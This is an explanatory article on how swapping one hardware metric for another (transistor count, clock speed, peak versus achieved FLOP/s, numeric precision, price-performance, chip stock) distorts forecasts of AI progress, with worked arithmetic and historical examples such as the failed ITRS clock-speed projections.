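# Metric Substitution Errors in Forecasting AI from Hardware Trends

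## What does each measure count, and how can swapping one for another spoil a forecast?

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often start from computer hardware because it has decades of records, while machine ability has few. A forecaster fits a growth rate to a recorded quantity, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the amount of arithmetic a dollar buys, then extends it some years ahead to estimate when machines should reach some level of ability. The recorded quantity is a *proxy*, measured in place of the one the forecaster cares about. A *metric substitution error* is the error that results from giving one quantity the growth rate or level of another.

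The quantities that people loosely call "AI hardware" or "compute" grow at very different rates. In November 2026, *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, listed annual growth of 5× for the computation used to train leading language models, 2.5× for the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, and 1.49× for chip performance per dollar. Over five years, those rates would multiply the three quantities by about 3,100, 98 and 7, respectively.

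### From the transistor to the training run

*Transistor count* is the number of transistors, or tiny electrical switches, on a chip. Moore's law is only the observation that this number doubles about every two years. *Clock speed* is the number of cycles a processor completes per second, measured in hertz. Designs differ in how much work they do per cycle, so clock speed is useful for comparing chips only within one family. Clock speed has risen only slowly since the early 2000s, while transistor counts have kept climbing.

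A *FLOP* is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of numbers that the machine stores in something like scientific notation. FLOP measure an amount of work, while *FLOP/s*, floating-point operations per second, measures speed, just as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. Speed depends on *precision*, the number of bits the chip uses for each number, and the same chip achieves more FLOP/s with fewer bits. Most chips can multiply and add in one instruction, which Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts as two FLOP and some software tools count as one, so FLOP counts for the same program can differ by a factor of two.

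*FLOP per dollar*, or price-performance, is how much arithmetic a dollar of hardware buys. *Memory bandwidth* is the number of bytes per second a processor can read from or write to its memory. SemiAnalysis' *Memory bandwidth* compares it to the width of a pipe that feeds the arithmetic units. When moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic, extra FLOP/s add little speed.

All of these measures can apply to a single chip. When NVIDIA (2022) introduced the H100, an AI processor that has since become a common reference point, it listed 80 billion transistors and a memory bandwidth of 3 terabytes per second. The preliminary speeds were 60 trillion FLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and, on the units that multiply matrices, 1,000 trillion for 16-bit arithmetic and 2,000 trillion for 8-bit. The 8-bit figure doubles to 4,000 trillion if the program lets the chip skip zeros. The highest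 of these speeds is 67 times the lowest.

The comparison with the previous chip, the A100, has the same problem. NVIDIA claimed about six times the peak throughput and attributed the gain to four factors that multiply to 6.3: 22% more processing blocks, twice the work per block per cycle, another doubling from the switch to 8-bit numbers, and a clock about 1.3 times faster. Without the change of precision, the gain on matrix arithmetic was 3.2-fold, and memory bandwidth not quite doubled. Applying the sixfold figure to a program limited by memory bandwidth would overstate the speed-up about threefold.

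*Training compute* is the total FLOP spent on training a model, that is, on adjusting its parameters until it performs well. *Inference* is running the trained model to produce output. Epoch AI describes two ways to estimate training compute. One counts operations from the design of the model: the cost of one forward pass, times three (the backward pass that computes the corrections costs about twice as much as the forward one), times the number of examples processed. The other works from the hardware:

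training compute = training time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that chips achieve. They fall short of the peak because they wait for memory and for one another, and Epoch AI suggests a utilization of 0.3 for large language models. If 10,000 chips with a peak of 1,000 trillion FLOP/s each run for 100 days, the datasheet speed gives 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, while the achieved speed gives 2.6 × 10^25. For scale, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the largest training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

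### The chain as a product

A developer's money buys a number of chips equal to spending divided by price, and each chip works at its achieved speed for as long as the run lasts. With the working life of a chip brought in, the same calculation splits into three factors:

training compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × share of the hardware's life used

FLOP per dollar here means the arithmetic a chip performs over its working life, divided by its price. The third factor, the share of that life a training run uses, is needed because a developer buys chips for years but occupies them with one run for months. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the hardware behind OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, while the training run cost $40 million in hardware value and energy. The paper assumed that chips lose value at the rate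 newer chips improve in arithmetic per dollar, which leaves a chip with about 72% of its value after a year, and it charged the run for the value lost while it lasted. At that rate, a three-month run uses up about 8% of a chip's value. "Spending" can therefore mean either of two numbers that differ by a factor of twenty. The smaller one already includes the share of life used, so a forecaster who starts from it and multiplies by that share again counts it twice.

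When quantities multiply, so do their growth factors. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) multiplied spending growth of about 2.6× a year by growth in FLOP per dollar of about 1.35× and got 3.5× for training compute. Epoch AI split the growth in training compute differently: the speed of each chip rose 1.41× a year, the number of chips 1.69× and the length of training runs 1.53×. These multiply to 3.65×, somewhat less than the 4.17× that Epoch AI measured directly, because not every model has data for every factor. Each factor's share of the growth can be calculated from its logarithm, since logarithms add when factors multiply. Faster chips account for roughly a quarter of the growth, more chips for two fifths and longer runs for a third, so chip speed alone leaves out about three quarters of the growth.

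Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* writes the chain in nearly the same form, with run length as the third factor, and then adds a term for software:

effective compute = training compute × compute-equivalent gain

*Software progress* is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given capability, through better algorithms or data. The *compute-equivalent gain* measures this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines a new method's gain as f(C) if training with it on C/f(C) FLOP matches the performance of the old method on C FLOP. In an example from *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, a model trained on twice the FLOP of another, with a method that needs half as much FLOP for the same performance, has four times the effective compute.

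Unlike FLOP, effective compute is defined only relative to a reference method and a test of performance, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) stresses. As the notation f(C) indicates, the gain can depend on the size of the run, so a figure that researchers obtain by comparing small models may not hold for large ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the usual shortcut of assuming a constant gain with a graph of capability against compute, in which better software shifts the whole line sideways by a fixed distance. If the new line is steeper than the old one, the distance between them varies, and no single figure describes the gain.

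*Capability*, the last link, is what a system can do, and no formula derives it from the earlier links. For AI research, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all, and efficiency as the output per unit of compute on those tasks. This compute is the inference compute that runs the AI researchers, not the training compute that created them. In Tadepalli's model, neither capability nor efficiency makes up for the other, because even vast amounts of AI labour on some tasks leave the project waiting for humans on the rest. The two have also grown at different rates. The calibration has efficiency on fixed tasks growing about 2.5× a year. The *time horizon*, the length of task (measured in skilled-human time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate, grew about 6.9× a year, which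 includes the effect of growing training compute.

### When the conversion factor drifts

If the quantity of interest T equals a proxy P times a conversion factor c, a forecaster who gives T the growth rate of P assumes that c is constant. If that is true, the substitution is harmless, however crude the proxy. If c changes, T's growth factor is P's growth factor times c's, so the forecast is off by c's growth factor.

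Most real conversion factors change over time. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6× in a year while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6×, so the factor between them rose by nearly 80% in that year. Training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and a forecaster who left out this growth would underestimate training compute by a factor of 5.4 after five years. But Epoch AI also expects runs longer than about nine months not to be worthwhile. The trend reaches that limit around 2027, and a forecaster who kept applying the 1.4× growth after that would overestimate training compute.

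Three formulas give the size of the damage. With a doubling time of d months, the yearly growth factor is

G = 2^(12/d)

If the forecaster assumes one growth factor and the truth is another, then after t years

error in level = (assumed G / true G)^t

and the time it takes a quantity to grow by a target ratio R is

years to target = ln R / ln G

Suppose a quantity doubles every 24 months, but a forecaster uses the growth rate of a proxy that doubles every 18 months. The quantity grows by a factor of 1.41 a year and the proxy by 1.59, so c, the ratio of the quantity to the proxy, falls by only 11% a year. After two years the forecast is 26% too high, an error that a few noisy data points could easily hide. After ten years the quantity has grown 32-fold, while the forecast growth is about 102-fold, too high by a factor of 3.2.

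The same two rates give these errors in dates:

| Target growth | Forecast (18-month doubling) | Truth (24-month doubling) | Late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5.0 years | 6.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 100-fold | 10.0 years | 13.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 1,000-fold | 14.9 years | 19.9 years | 5.0 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 29.9 years | 39.9 years | 10.0 years |

Every target takes a third longer to reach than predicted. The error in the date therefore grows in proportion to the length of the forecast, while the error in the level compounds. In the last row, the quantity has grown only about 32,000-fold by the predicted year, about a thirtieth of the forecast, and it takes ten more years to close the gap. The error in level matters to someone deciding how much electricity to plan for, and the error in date matters to someone asking when a threshold will be crossed.

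If a forecast has the right growth rate but a starting level that is off by a factor of k, its date is off by ln k / ln G years, where G is the annual growth factor, however far ahead the forecast reaches. Mistaking peak speed for achieved speed at a utilization of 0.3 makes k about 3.3. The resulting error is three and a half years for a quantity that doubles every two years, and nine months for training compute growing 5× a year. Faster growth reduces the error from a wrong starting level, but not the error from a wrong growth rate.

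### Four kinds of slip

In forecasts of AI the substitutions come in four recurring kinds.

- Peak speed stands in for achieved speed, as when someone multiplies datasheet figures although large training runs typically reach 30–50% of them, by Epoch AI's estimate.
- One chip stands in for the whole stock, as when the 1.49× yearly gain in performance per dollar passes for the growth of all the computing power in use, which also depends on how many chips people buy.
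- A fixed old task stands in for the frontier, as when the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a result that leading models have already reached, which MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) put at 16- to 60-fold, passes for the speed at which the leading models themselves improve.
- An input stands in for an outcome, as when ten times the compute, or ten times the effective compute, passes for ten times the ability.

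Swapping an input for an outcome is the hardest of these errors to correct. Forecasters can measure how utilization and chip numbers change and put the missing factor back, but capability has no agreed unit. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, has risen linearly by about 14 points a year since late 2024, while training compute has multiplied by five each year. The index has no natural zero, so twice the score does not mean twice the ability, and the growth formulas above cannot be applied to it directly.

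## Why did more transistors stop meaning faster processors?

For about thirty years, forecasters could use the growth rate of transistor counts to roughly predict the growth of processor speed. This stopped working around 2005, although transistor counts kept growing. Moore's law, the usual basis for such forecasts, describes transistor counts rather than speed.

### What Moore predicted, and how it became 18 months

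Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, asked in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) how many components a manufacturer should put on a chip to minimize the cost per component. More components share the cost of the silicon and the package, but a larger circuit is also more likely to contain a defect, so past some point the cost per component rises again. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. The lowest-cost number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore projected that it would keep doubling for ten years, to 65,000 in 1975.

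Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the roughly 65,000-fold growth in components per chip since 1959 into its sources. Larger chips contributed a factor of 20, finer lines a factor of 32, and cleverer circuits and devices, which wasted less of the surface, the remaining factor of about 100. Moore thought this last source could give at most another factor of four, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years by the end of the decade.

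The 18-month figure came from David House, then an Intel executive. According to *Moore's Law to rule for another decade* (Kanellos, 2003), House concluded that Moore's revised pace would double computer *performance* every 18 months. "House said 18 months, not me," Moore told a conference in 2003, and he had already disowned the figure in a 1997 Scientific American interview, *Gordon E. Moore*. House's rate is higher because a computer gains from faster transistors as well as from more of them. If performance doubles every 18 months and transistor count every 24, everything other than the count contributes about 1.12× a year.

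People soon confused which rate applied to which quantity. eWeek, reporting the same 2003 speech, says House predicted that the number of *transistors* would double in 18 months. Chemeketa Community College's online textbook *Moore's Law* uses the name for the idea that processing power doubles every year and a half. Intel's *Press Kit*, by contrast, describes transistors doubling every two years.

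Even the performance version was a little fast. Kanellos put the actual doubling time at about 20 months and judged that House had come close. If performance had doubled every 20 months from 1975 to 2003, a forecast that assumed 18 months would have been 3.6 times too high by 2003.

### Why smaller transistors were also faster

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published rules for shrinking a transistor without making the chip hotter. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) calls these rules necessary, though not sufficient, for Moore's law, since a chip that gained transistors without them would eventually melt. Moore had already noted in a short passage on heat in 1965 that smaller dimensions allow higher speed at the same power per unit area.

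Suppose a new manufacturing generation makes every dimension of the transistor 1.4 times smaller and engineers lower the supply voltage by the same factor.

1. Each transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip.
2. A transistor switches by filling or emptying a small store of electric charge. The store (its capacitance) is 1.4 times smaller, so the transistor switches 1.4 times faster and the clock can rise by that much.
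3. The energy of one switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared. It falls by 1.4 × 1.4², or about 2.7.
4. Power is energy per switch times switches per second. Each transistor therefore uses 1.4/2.7, or about half, of the power it used before.
5. Twice as many transistors at half the power each give the same heat per unit area.

Most of the power savings under Dennard's rules come from lowering the voltage. The lecture slides *CMOS VLSI Design* compare those rules with shrinking at constant voltage, where the power of each gate rises with every shrink if designers run the gates as fast as they can go. The table applies the same formulas to one generation, at two lower clock speeds.

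| Change in one generation | Voltage falls 1.4×, clock rises 1.4× | Voltage fixed, clock rises 1.4× | Voltage fixed, clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| Energy per switch | 0.36× | 0.71× | 0.71× |
| Power per transistor | 0.51× | 1× | 0.71× |
| Heat per unit area | 1× | 2× | 1.4× |

While voltage was falling, clock speed was a decent proxy for transistor count. Between 1991 and 2001, the clock speed of leading processors rose from 100 MHz to 2 GHz, or 35% a year, and the number of transistors rose from 1.2 million to 42 million, or 43% a year, according to *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors* (Young, 2005), a lecture on chip design.

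Dennard scaling accounts for only about half of that rise in clock speed. Industry planners estimated that clock speed doubled with each generation, with a factor of 1.4 from faster transistors and another 1.4 from *pipelining*, which splits each instruction into shorter steps so that less has to happen in each cycle. Pipelining can shorten a cycle only so far, because each step needs some time to pass its result to the next. It also raises clock speed more than useful speed, because a processor with many short steps loses more cycles whenever it has to discard work and start again.

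### Leakage and heat

A transistor is a switch that should pass no current below a certain *threshold voltage*. In practice some current leaks through, and the leakage grows about tenfold for every tenth of a volt that engineers take off the threshold. Lowering the supply voltage without lowering the threshold slows the transistor, because its speed depends on the gap between the two. For decades the threshold was high enough that leakage did not matter. By about 2004 leakage accounted for a serious share of the chip's power, and electrons had also begun tunnelling through insulating layers only a few atoms thick. Engineers stopped lowering the threshold, so the supply voltage stayed at around one volt, and chips moved from the first column of the table to the second.

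Designers could not force the clock speed up either. A faster clock needs higher voltage, and Naffziger (2006), in slides for chip designers, pointed out that power rises with the square of voltage. Power also rises in proportion to clock speed, so a 20% faster clock that needs 20% more voltage uses about 73% more power. The slides also show chips whose top speeds differed by a factor of 1.25 while their leakage differed by a factor of more than three, so a manufacturer that picked its fastest chips could get some very hot ones.

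Dennard's 1974 paper already noted that leakage below the threshold voltage does not scale. In his 2003 speech, Moore described growing power loss through leakage and said, "I don't want a kilowatt in my laptop." Engineers knew about the problem but could not tell in advance whether someone would find a way around it, as they had around earlier limits.

### The clock forecasts

*The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001), a consensus document that chip manufacturers and suppliers used for planning, projected on-chip clock speeds fifteen years ahead. Its starting point looked sound. Design & Reuse (2001) reported that processor makers were reaching the 2.1 GHz that the previous edition had set for 2001.

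| Year | ITRS 2001 projection | Shipped processor | Projection ÷ shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 GHz | 2.0 GHz | 0.8 |
| 2005 | 5.2 GHz | 3.8 GHz | 1.4 |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 4.2 GHz | 6.8 |

The shipped speeds for 2001 and 2005 come from Young. The 2016 speed is the peak for Intel's Core i7-6700K, its leading mainstream desktop processor that year. ITRS projected the fastest local clock anywhere on a chip, which can run faster than the chip-wide clock, so the 2005 gap may be partly due to a difference in definition. That difference cannot explain the nearly sevenfold gap for 2016. Intel's Core i9-14900KS reached 6.2 GHz in short bursts in 2024, and ITRS's projection for 2016 was 4.6 times that speed.

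ITRS predicted transistor counts far better than clock speeds. It projected 8.8 billion transistors for a high-performance processor in 2016, and Intel's 22-core server chip of that year had 7.2 billion. Intel's chip was also about 50% larger than ITRS had assumed, so its transistor density was below the projection by a factor of 1.8, but this is still a much smaller error than the one for clock speed.

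ITRS gave the clock its own growth rate, 21% a year against 26% for transistors, and expected clock growth to slow well below the 35% of the 1990s. But it wrongly assumed that the supply voltage of fast processors would fall from 1.1 volts in 2001 to 0.4 volts in 2016, which would have cut the energy of each switch by a factor of 7.6. If the voltage had stayed at 1.1 volts and everything else in the roadmap had come true, the same power would have supported a clock of 28.8/7.6, or 3.8 GHz. This is close to the real figure partly by luck, since ITRS also allowed a chip 288 watts, about three times what the desktop part used. But it does suggest that most of the miss comes from the voltage forecast.

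In defence of ITRS, these numbers were partly targets that companies tried to beat. Moore told *Scientific American* that his law had become a self-fulfilling prophecy because firms spent whatever it took to stay on the curve. Firms could pay for finer features, but spending could not change how leakage depends on voltage. The 2007 edition cut projected clock growth from 17% a year to about 8%, starting from 4.7 GHz, and added a power limit of about 120 watts. At that rate, clock speed would still have reached 9.4 GHz in 2016, more than double what Intel's chip reached. Later editions cut the rate to about 4%.

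Intel's public forecasts of clock speed were also too high. In December 2000 it announced an experimental 30-nanometre transistor and said this would make 10 GHz processors possible within five to ten years. Ten years later its fastest chips ran below 4 GHz, so the forecast was at least 2.5 times too high.

Clock speed is itself only a proxy for how quickly a processor finishes a program. Designers kept finding ways to do more per cycle, so the speed of a single *thread*, one sequence of instructions that must run in order, improved more than clock speed did. In their textbook *Computer Architecture*, John Hennessy and David Patterson put single-thread growth at 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% until 2011, 12% until 2015 and 3.5% after that. That is about 9× from 2003 to 2018. House's rule would have predicted ten doublings, or 1,024×, which is over a hundred times too high, and the two-year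 rule would have been about twenty times too high.

### Cores, vector units and dark silicon

In April 2005, Intel and AMD both announced top-end desktop processors with two *cores*, or complete processors, on one chip. SOC Design's *Live Law, Dying Corollaries* (2005) attributed the change to waste heat, which had led the companies to conclude that they could no longer gain speed by raising the clock rate, even though transistor counts were still rising each year under Moore's law. Designers also widened the *vector units*, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once. A core that adds one pair of numbers per cycle at 3 GHz does 3 billion FLOP/s. With two vector units that each do sixteen 32-bit multiplications and sixteen additions per cycle, the same core does 192 billion FLOP/s at the same clock rate.

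A faster clock speeds up every part of a program. Extra cores and wider vectors speed up only the parts that can run side by side. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the argument in 1967 that became Amdahl's law. If a share p of the running time can be spread evenly over N cores and the rest cannot, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

| Share that can run in parallel | 2 cores | 16 cores | 1,024 cores | Limit |
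|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3× | 1.9× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 90% | 1.8× | 6.4× | 9.9× | 10× |
| 99.9% | 2.0× | 15.8× | 506× | 1,000× |

If four doublings of the transistor count all go into cores, a program that is 90% parallel runs 6.4× faster. A forecaster who assumes that speed grows as fast as the transistor count would expect 16×. Six more doublings, a 64-fold increase in hardware, make the program only another 1.5× faster.

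Heat limits the cores as well. With voltage and clock speed both fixed, each generation still produces 1.4 times as much heat per unit area (last column of the table on shrinking). If the cooling stays the same, only about 71% of the transistors can switch at once after one generation, and about half after two. Engineers call the part that has to stay off *dark silicon*. In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (2011), Hadi Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues combined measurements of more than 150 processors with projections of how transistors would improve. They estimated that 21% of a fixed-size chip would have to be off at the 22-nanometre generation and more than half at 8 nanometres. This is less dark silicon than the calculation above gives, because they still expected some help from better transistors. Over five generations, through 2024, they expected common parallel programs to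 speed up by 7.9× on average, compared with 32× if speed had doubled each generation.

Their model covered chips made of many general-purpose cores, resembling those in either ordinary processors or graphics processors. Because a chip with dark silicon cannot power all its transistors at once, it makes sense to use some of them for specialised circuits that do a single job with little energy and sit idle otherwise. Shekhar Borkar, a research fellow at Intel, was already proposing dedicated sections of this kind in 2003, at the conference where Moore spoke. Data centres turned to graphics processors partly for the same reason, according to Fortune (2015), which listed climate simulation and trading desks' random-sampling calculations among the jobs that suit them.

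Neural-network training suits parallel chips even better, because most of the work is multiplying matrices. The product of two matrices with a thousand rows and columns has a million entries, each of which a chip can compute without waiting for the others. Training also runs many examples through the same model and averages the corrections, so the examples can be split across chips. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job size, but AI developers have used extra hardware to train larger models on more data, which keeps the parallel share of the work very high. Training can also use less precise numbers, which most other software cannot.

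Arithmetic speed per AI chip has kept rising by about 1.4× a year, so a forecaster who saw clock speeds stall in 2005 and concluded that computing had stalled would have been badly wrong about AI. The rise fits the futurist Ray Kurzweil's claim that price-performance keeps improving beyond any one technology. NVIDIA's H100 runs at just under 2 GHz, about the same clock speed as Young's leading processor for 2001, but has some 1,900 times as many transistors.

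## What do FLOP/s and FLOP per dollar leave out?

The arithmetic speed of AI chips has grown 1.38× a year measured in 16-bit operations and 1.28× a year measured in 32-bit operations. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) give both rates in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, citing a 2023 study by Hobbhahn and colleagues and a 2025 study by Rahman. Over ten years, the two trends diverge by about a factor of two. A FLOP/s figure also depends on whether it gives peak or achieved speed, and a FLOP per dollar figure depends on whose spending the forecaster counts.

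### Bits per number

A chip that works with 8-bit numbers moves half as much data as one that works with 16-bit numbers and needs a smaller circuit for each multiplication, so it can usually do at least twice as many multiplications per second. The smaller format also adds rounding error, which Pilz and colleagues compare to writing "$15 billion" for a sum known to the cent. Neural networks tolerate a good deal of rounding. Developers moved training from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers in the late 2010s and have begun moving to 8-bit ones.

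Blackwell, the generation of NVIDIA chips after the H100's, added units for 4-bit numbers. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives the GB300, a Blackwell chip, 5,000 trillion FLOP/s at 8 bits and 15,000 trillion at 4 bits. The 4-bit figure is 250 times the H100's 60 trillion ordinary 32-bit FLOP/s. A factor of 33 of this gain comes from using 8-bit matrix units, which the H100 already had. The GB300 is 2.5 times faster than the H100 at 8 bits, and the change to 4 bits supplies the remaining factor of 3.

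Precision can change a comparison between countries just as much. IFP estimated the US lead over China in AI computing power made in 2026, assuming that China gets no American chips, legally or by smuggling. The lead was 21-fold with Blackwell chips rated at 8 bits and 49-fold with them rated at 4 bits. Switching to 4 bits triples the rating of a B300, the top Blackwell chip, but adds nothing to China's total because China's own chips cannot do 4-bit arithmetic. The lead grows only 2.3-fold, presumably because some American chips, including Google's and Amazon's, do not support 4-bit training either.

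An earlier IFP report put the lead at 31-fold using *total processing performance*, the measure in US export rules, which multiplies FLOP/s by the number of bits in each operation. It gives the same score to 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second and 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is a fair comparison only for a program that can use either precision.

For training, the usable lead is probably closer to 21 than to 49. In late 2025 IFP knew of no developer that had used the extra 4-bit speed to train a flagship model, and most developers still trained in 16 bits. NVIDIA had trained a 12-billion-parameter model in its own 4-bit format with little loss of quality, but that model is small, and earlier formats took three to four years to spread. IFP expected companies to adopt 4-bit arithmetic in part, which would put the usable lead between the two figures.

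Gains from lower precision also run out. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and only two more are possible, to 2 bits and then 1. Pilz and colleagues therefore fitted their trends to speed in 16-bit calculations, which 92% of the systems in their data support. A trend in the highest speed at any precision would have implied that the move to fewer bits would continue indefinitely. They accept that the 16-bit figure misses some gains, since companies that moved to 8-bit training got more work out of their chips.

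### Peak speed, price and running cost

NVIDIA advertised the GB200, another Blackwell chip, as 30 times faster than the older H200 at inference. IFP took the claim apart as follows.

1. NVIDIA ran the GB200 at 4 bits and the H200 at 8. Comparing both at 8 bits removes a factor of 2.
2. The test used a very large model spread over many chips, which have to exchange data constantly. Blackwell systems join 72 chips with fast links and H200 systems join 8, and NVIDIA's own figures have the H200's achieved speed falling 3.5-fold as the job spreads from 8 chips to 64. IFP removed this factor too.
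3. A GB200 costs more, and a buyer could spend the difference on extra H200s. IFP put this factor at 2.5.

The three factors multiply to about 18, which leaves a 1.7-fold advantage per dollar. IFP's second step is the most open to dispute because it assumes that buyers could join H200s in larger groups, and the one product that did so no longer appears to be for sale. Industry experts told IFP that for large models at normal commercial response speeds, the H200 does 2.5 to 5 times worse per dollar, which is still far less than a 30-fold gap.

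Utilization, the share of peak speed that hardware achieves, may be rising. Among 22 models with data, Epoch AI found that it rose about 1.1× a year, a rate that would make it 1.6 times as high after five years. Epoch AI left the trend out of its account of training compute because the sample was so small.

Cloud rent is a second way to price a chip. IFP lists median rents for eight-chip servers, and the last column below shows peak speed divided by rent.

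| Server | Precision | Peak speed (quadrillion FLOP/s) | Rent | Speed per dollar of rent (H200 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 16-bit | 5 | $11.00 | 0.64 |
| H200 | 8-bit | 16 | $22.58 | 1.00 |
| B200 | 8-bit | 36 | $35.40 | 1.44 |
| B200 | 4-bit | 72 | $35.40 | 2.87 |
| B300 | 8-bit | 36 | $41.24 | 1.23 |
| B300 | 4-bit | 108 | $41.24 | 3.70 |

For a developer who trains in 8 bits, the B300 is worse value than the B200 because it does the same work for a higher rent. For a developer who can use 4 bits, it is 29% better value. At 8 bits, IFP rates the B300 as about 1.4 times better value than the H200 by purchase price and 1.2 times by rent.

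The most widely reproduced price-performance chart, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), plots peak 32-bit speed against purchase price. It leaves out low-precision arithmetic, rental prices, and the costs of electricity, cooling and buildings. Low-precision arithmetic makes modern chips better for AI than the chart shows, while electricity, cooling and buildings make computing more expensive.

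Those other costs are large. IFP, using Epoch AI's data on 41 clusters, assumed that servers make up 71% of the yearly cost of a training cluster, networking 19% and energy 10%. This split and the usual hardware prices both leave out the building. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate of $11.7 million per megawatt for data centres. At that price, the data centre for xAI's 300-megawatt Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, would add about $3.5 billion to the $7 billion cost of its hardware.

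The price of the chip itself is uncertain too. Pilz and colleagues assumed an average discount of 15%, but one US national laboratory appears to have got nearly 50%. The team expects its cost estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost nine times out of ten.

### How fast FLOP per dollar has grown

Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu's *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022) covered 470 graphics processors released from 2006 to 2021 and found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, a growth rate of 1.33× a year. A later Epoch AI estimate, based on a database of machine-learning hardware, was 1.35× a year, with a 90% interval from 1.25× to 1.47×.

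Epoch AI's newest estimate, from 2026, is 1.49× a year, with an interval from 1.36× to 1.66×. It covers 24 AI chips over the twelve quarters from 2023 through 2025. For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the total processing performance of all the chips sold by what buyers paid in constant dollars, then fitted an exponential trend to the results. The earlier studies tracked the chips on the market, while this estimate gives more weight to chips that sell in large numbers.

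Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The three years of data cover little more than one change of chip generation, so a fitted growth rate depends heavily on which part of the period a forecaster uses.

Part of the gain also depends on 4-bit arithmetic. The GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending in the last quarter of 2025, and its score assumes that buyers use its 4-bit units. Rated at 8 bits, it would score a third lower, below the GB200, and the average for that quarter would fall by about 18%. Given this and the wide interval, 1.49× is weak evidence that price-performance has been improving faster since the 1.35× estimate.

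On the new measure, Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 times as high per dollar as an H100, partly because Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the H100's price includes NVIDIA's large profit margin. The advantage is smaller for a company that rents the TPU from Google, because it pays Google a margin too.

### Chips, yearly sales and the total stock

Forecasters often quote growth in "AI compute" without saying whether they mean the speed of a chip, the computing power sold in a given period, or all the computing power in existence.

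| Quantity | Growth a year | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a typical AI chip, 16-bit | 1.38× | hardware studies of 2023 and 2025 |
| Performance per dollar of chips sold | 1.49× | 24 chips, 2023–2025 |
| Speed of leading AI supercomputers, 16-bit | 2.5× | 57 systems, 2019 to March 2025 |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |
| Total stock of AI computing power | 3.3× | since 2022 |
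| Largest single AI data centre | 3.3× | since August 2024 |

Pilz and colleagues selected the 57 systems in a dataset of about 500 that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened. The number of chips in a leading system grew 1.6× a year and the speed of each chip also grew 1.6×, which together raised total speed about 2.5× a year. Chip speed grew faster than the 1.38× for typical chips because leading systems use the best chips on sale. Hardware cost grew 1.9× a year, so speed per dollar grew 1.32×, close to the long-run price-performance trend. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so a few unreported systems could shift these rates.

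Computing power sold is spending times performance per dollar. Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures show how the mix between the two can change.

| Period | Spending on AI chips | Performance per dollar | Computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to early 2024 | 5.9× | 1.03× | 6.1× |
| Late 2023 to late 2024 | 2.5× | 1.4× | 3.6× |
| Late 2024 to late 2025 | 1.6× | 1.8× | 2.8× |

In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, buyers increased their spending almost sixfold on hardware that was hardly better per dollar. In 2025, better chips contributed more to the growth in AI computing than extra spending did. Someone who looked only at price-performance would have concluded that AI computing stood still in 2023 and took off in 2025, when its growth slowed. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that chips sold per quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023.

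The stock grows at a different rate from sales because it includes the sales of earlier years. Suppose chip makers sell 1 unit of computing power in the first year, 6 in the second, and then 2.5 times the previous year's sales each year (15, then 37.5). If no chips wear out, the stock at the end of each year is 1, 7, 22 and 59.5 units. It grows 7-fold, then 3.1-fold, then 2.7-fold, and its yearly growth keeps falling toward 2.5-fold. This helps explain why Epoch AI estimates that the total stock has grown 3.3× a year since 2022. Anyone who multiplies today's stock by 3.3 every year is assuming that the sales boom of 2023 will repeat.

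A single company's or site's computing power can grow faster than the total stock if its share of that stock rises. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months, which works out at 3.3× a year.

### Price-performance mistaken for training compute

The most serious mistake is to confuse growth in FLOP per dollar with growth in training compute. Epoch AI found that the training compute of the largest models grew 4.2× a year from 2018 to May 2024, and it estimates a rate of about 5× for leading language models since 2020. Better price-performance explains only a small part of this growth. Since price-performance grew 1.35× a year and run length 1.4×, spending on the hardware used for a run must have grown about 2.2× a year (4.2 / (1.35 × 1.4)).

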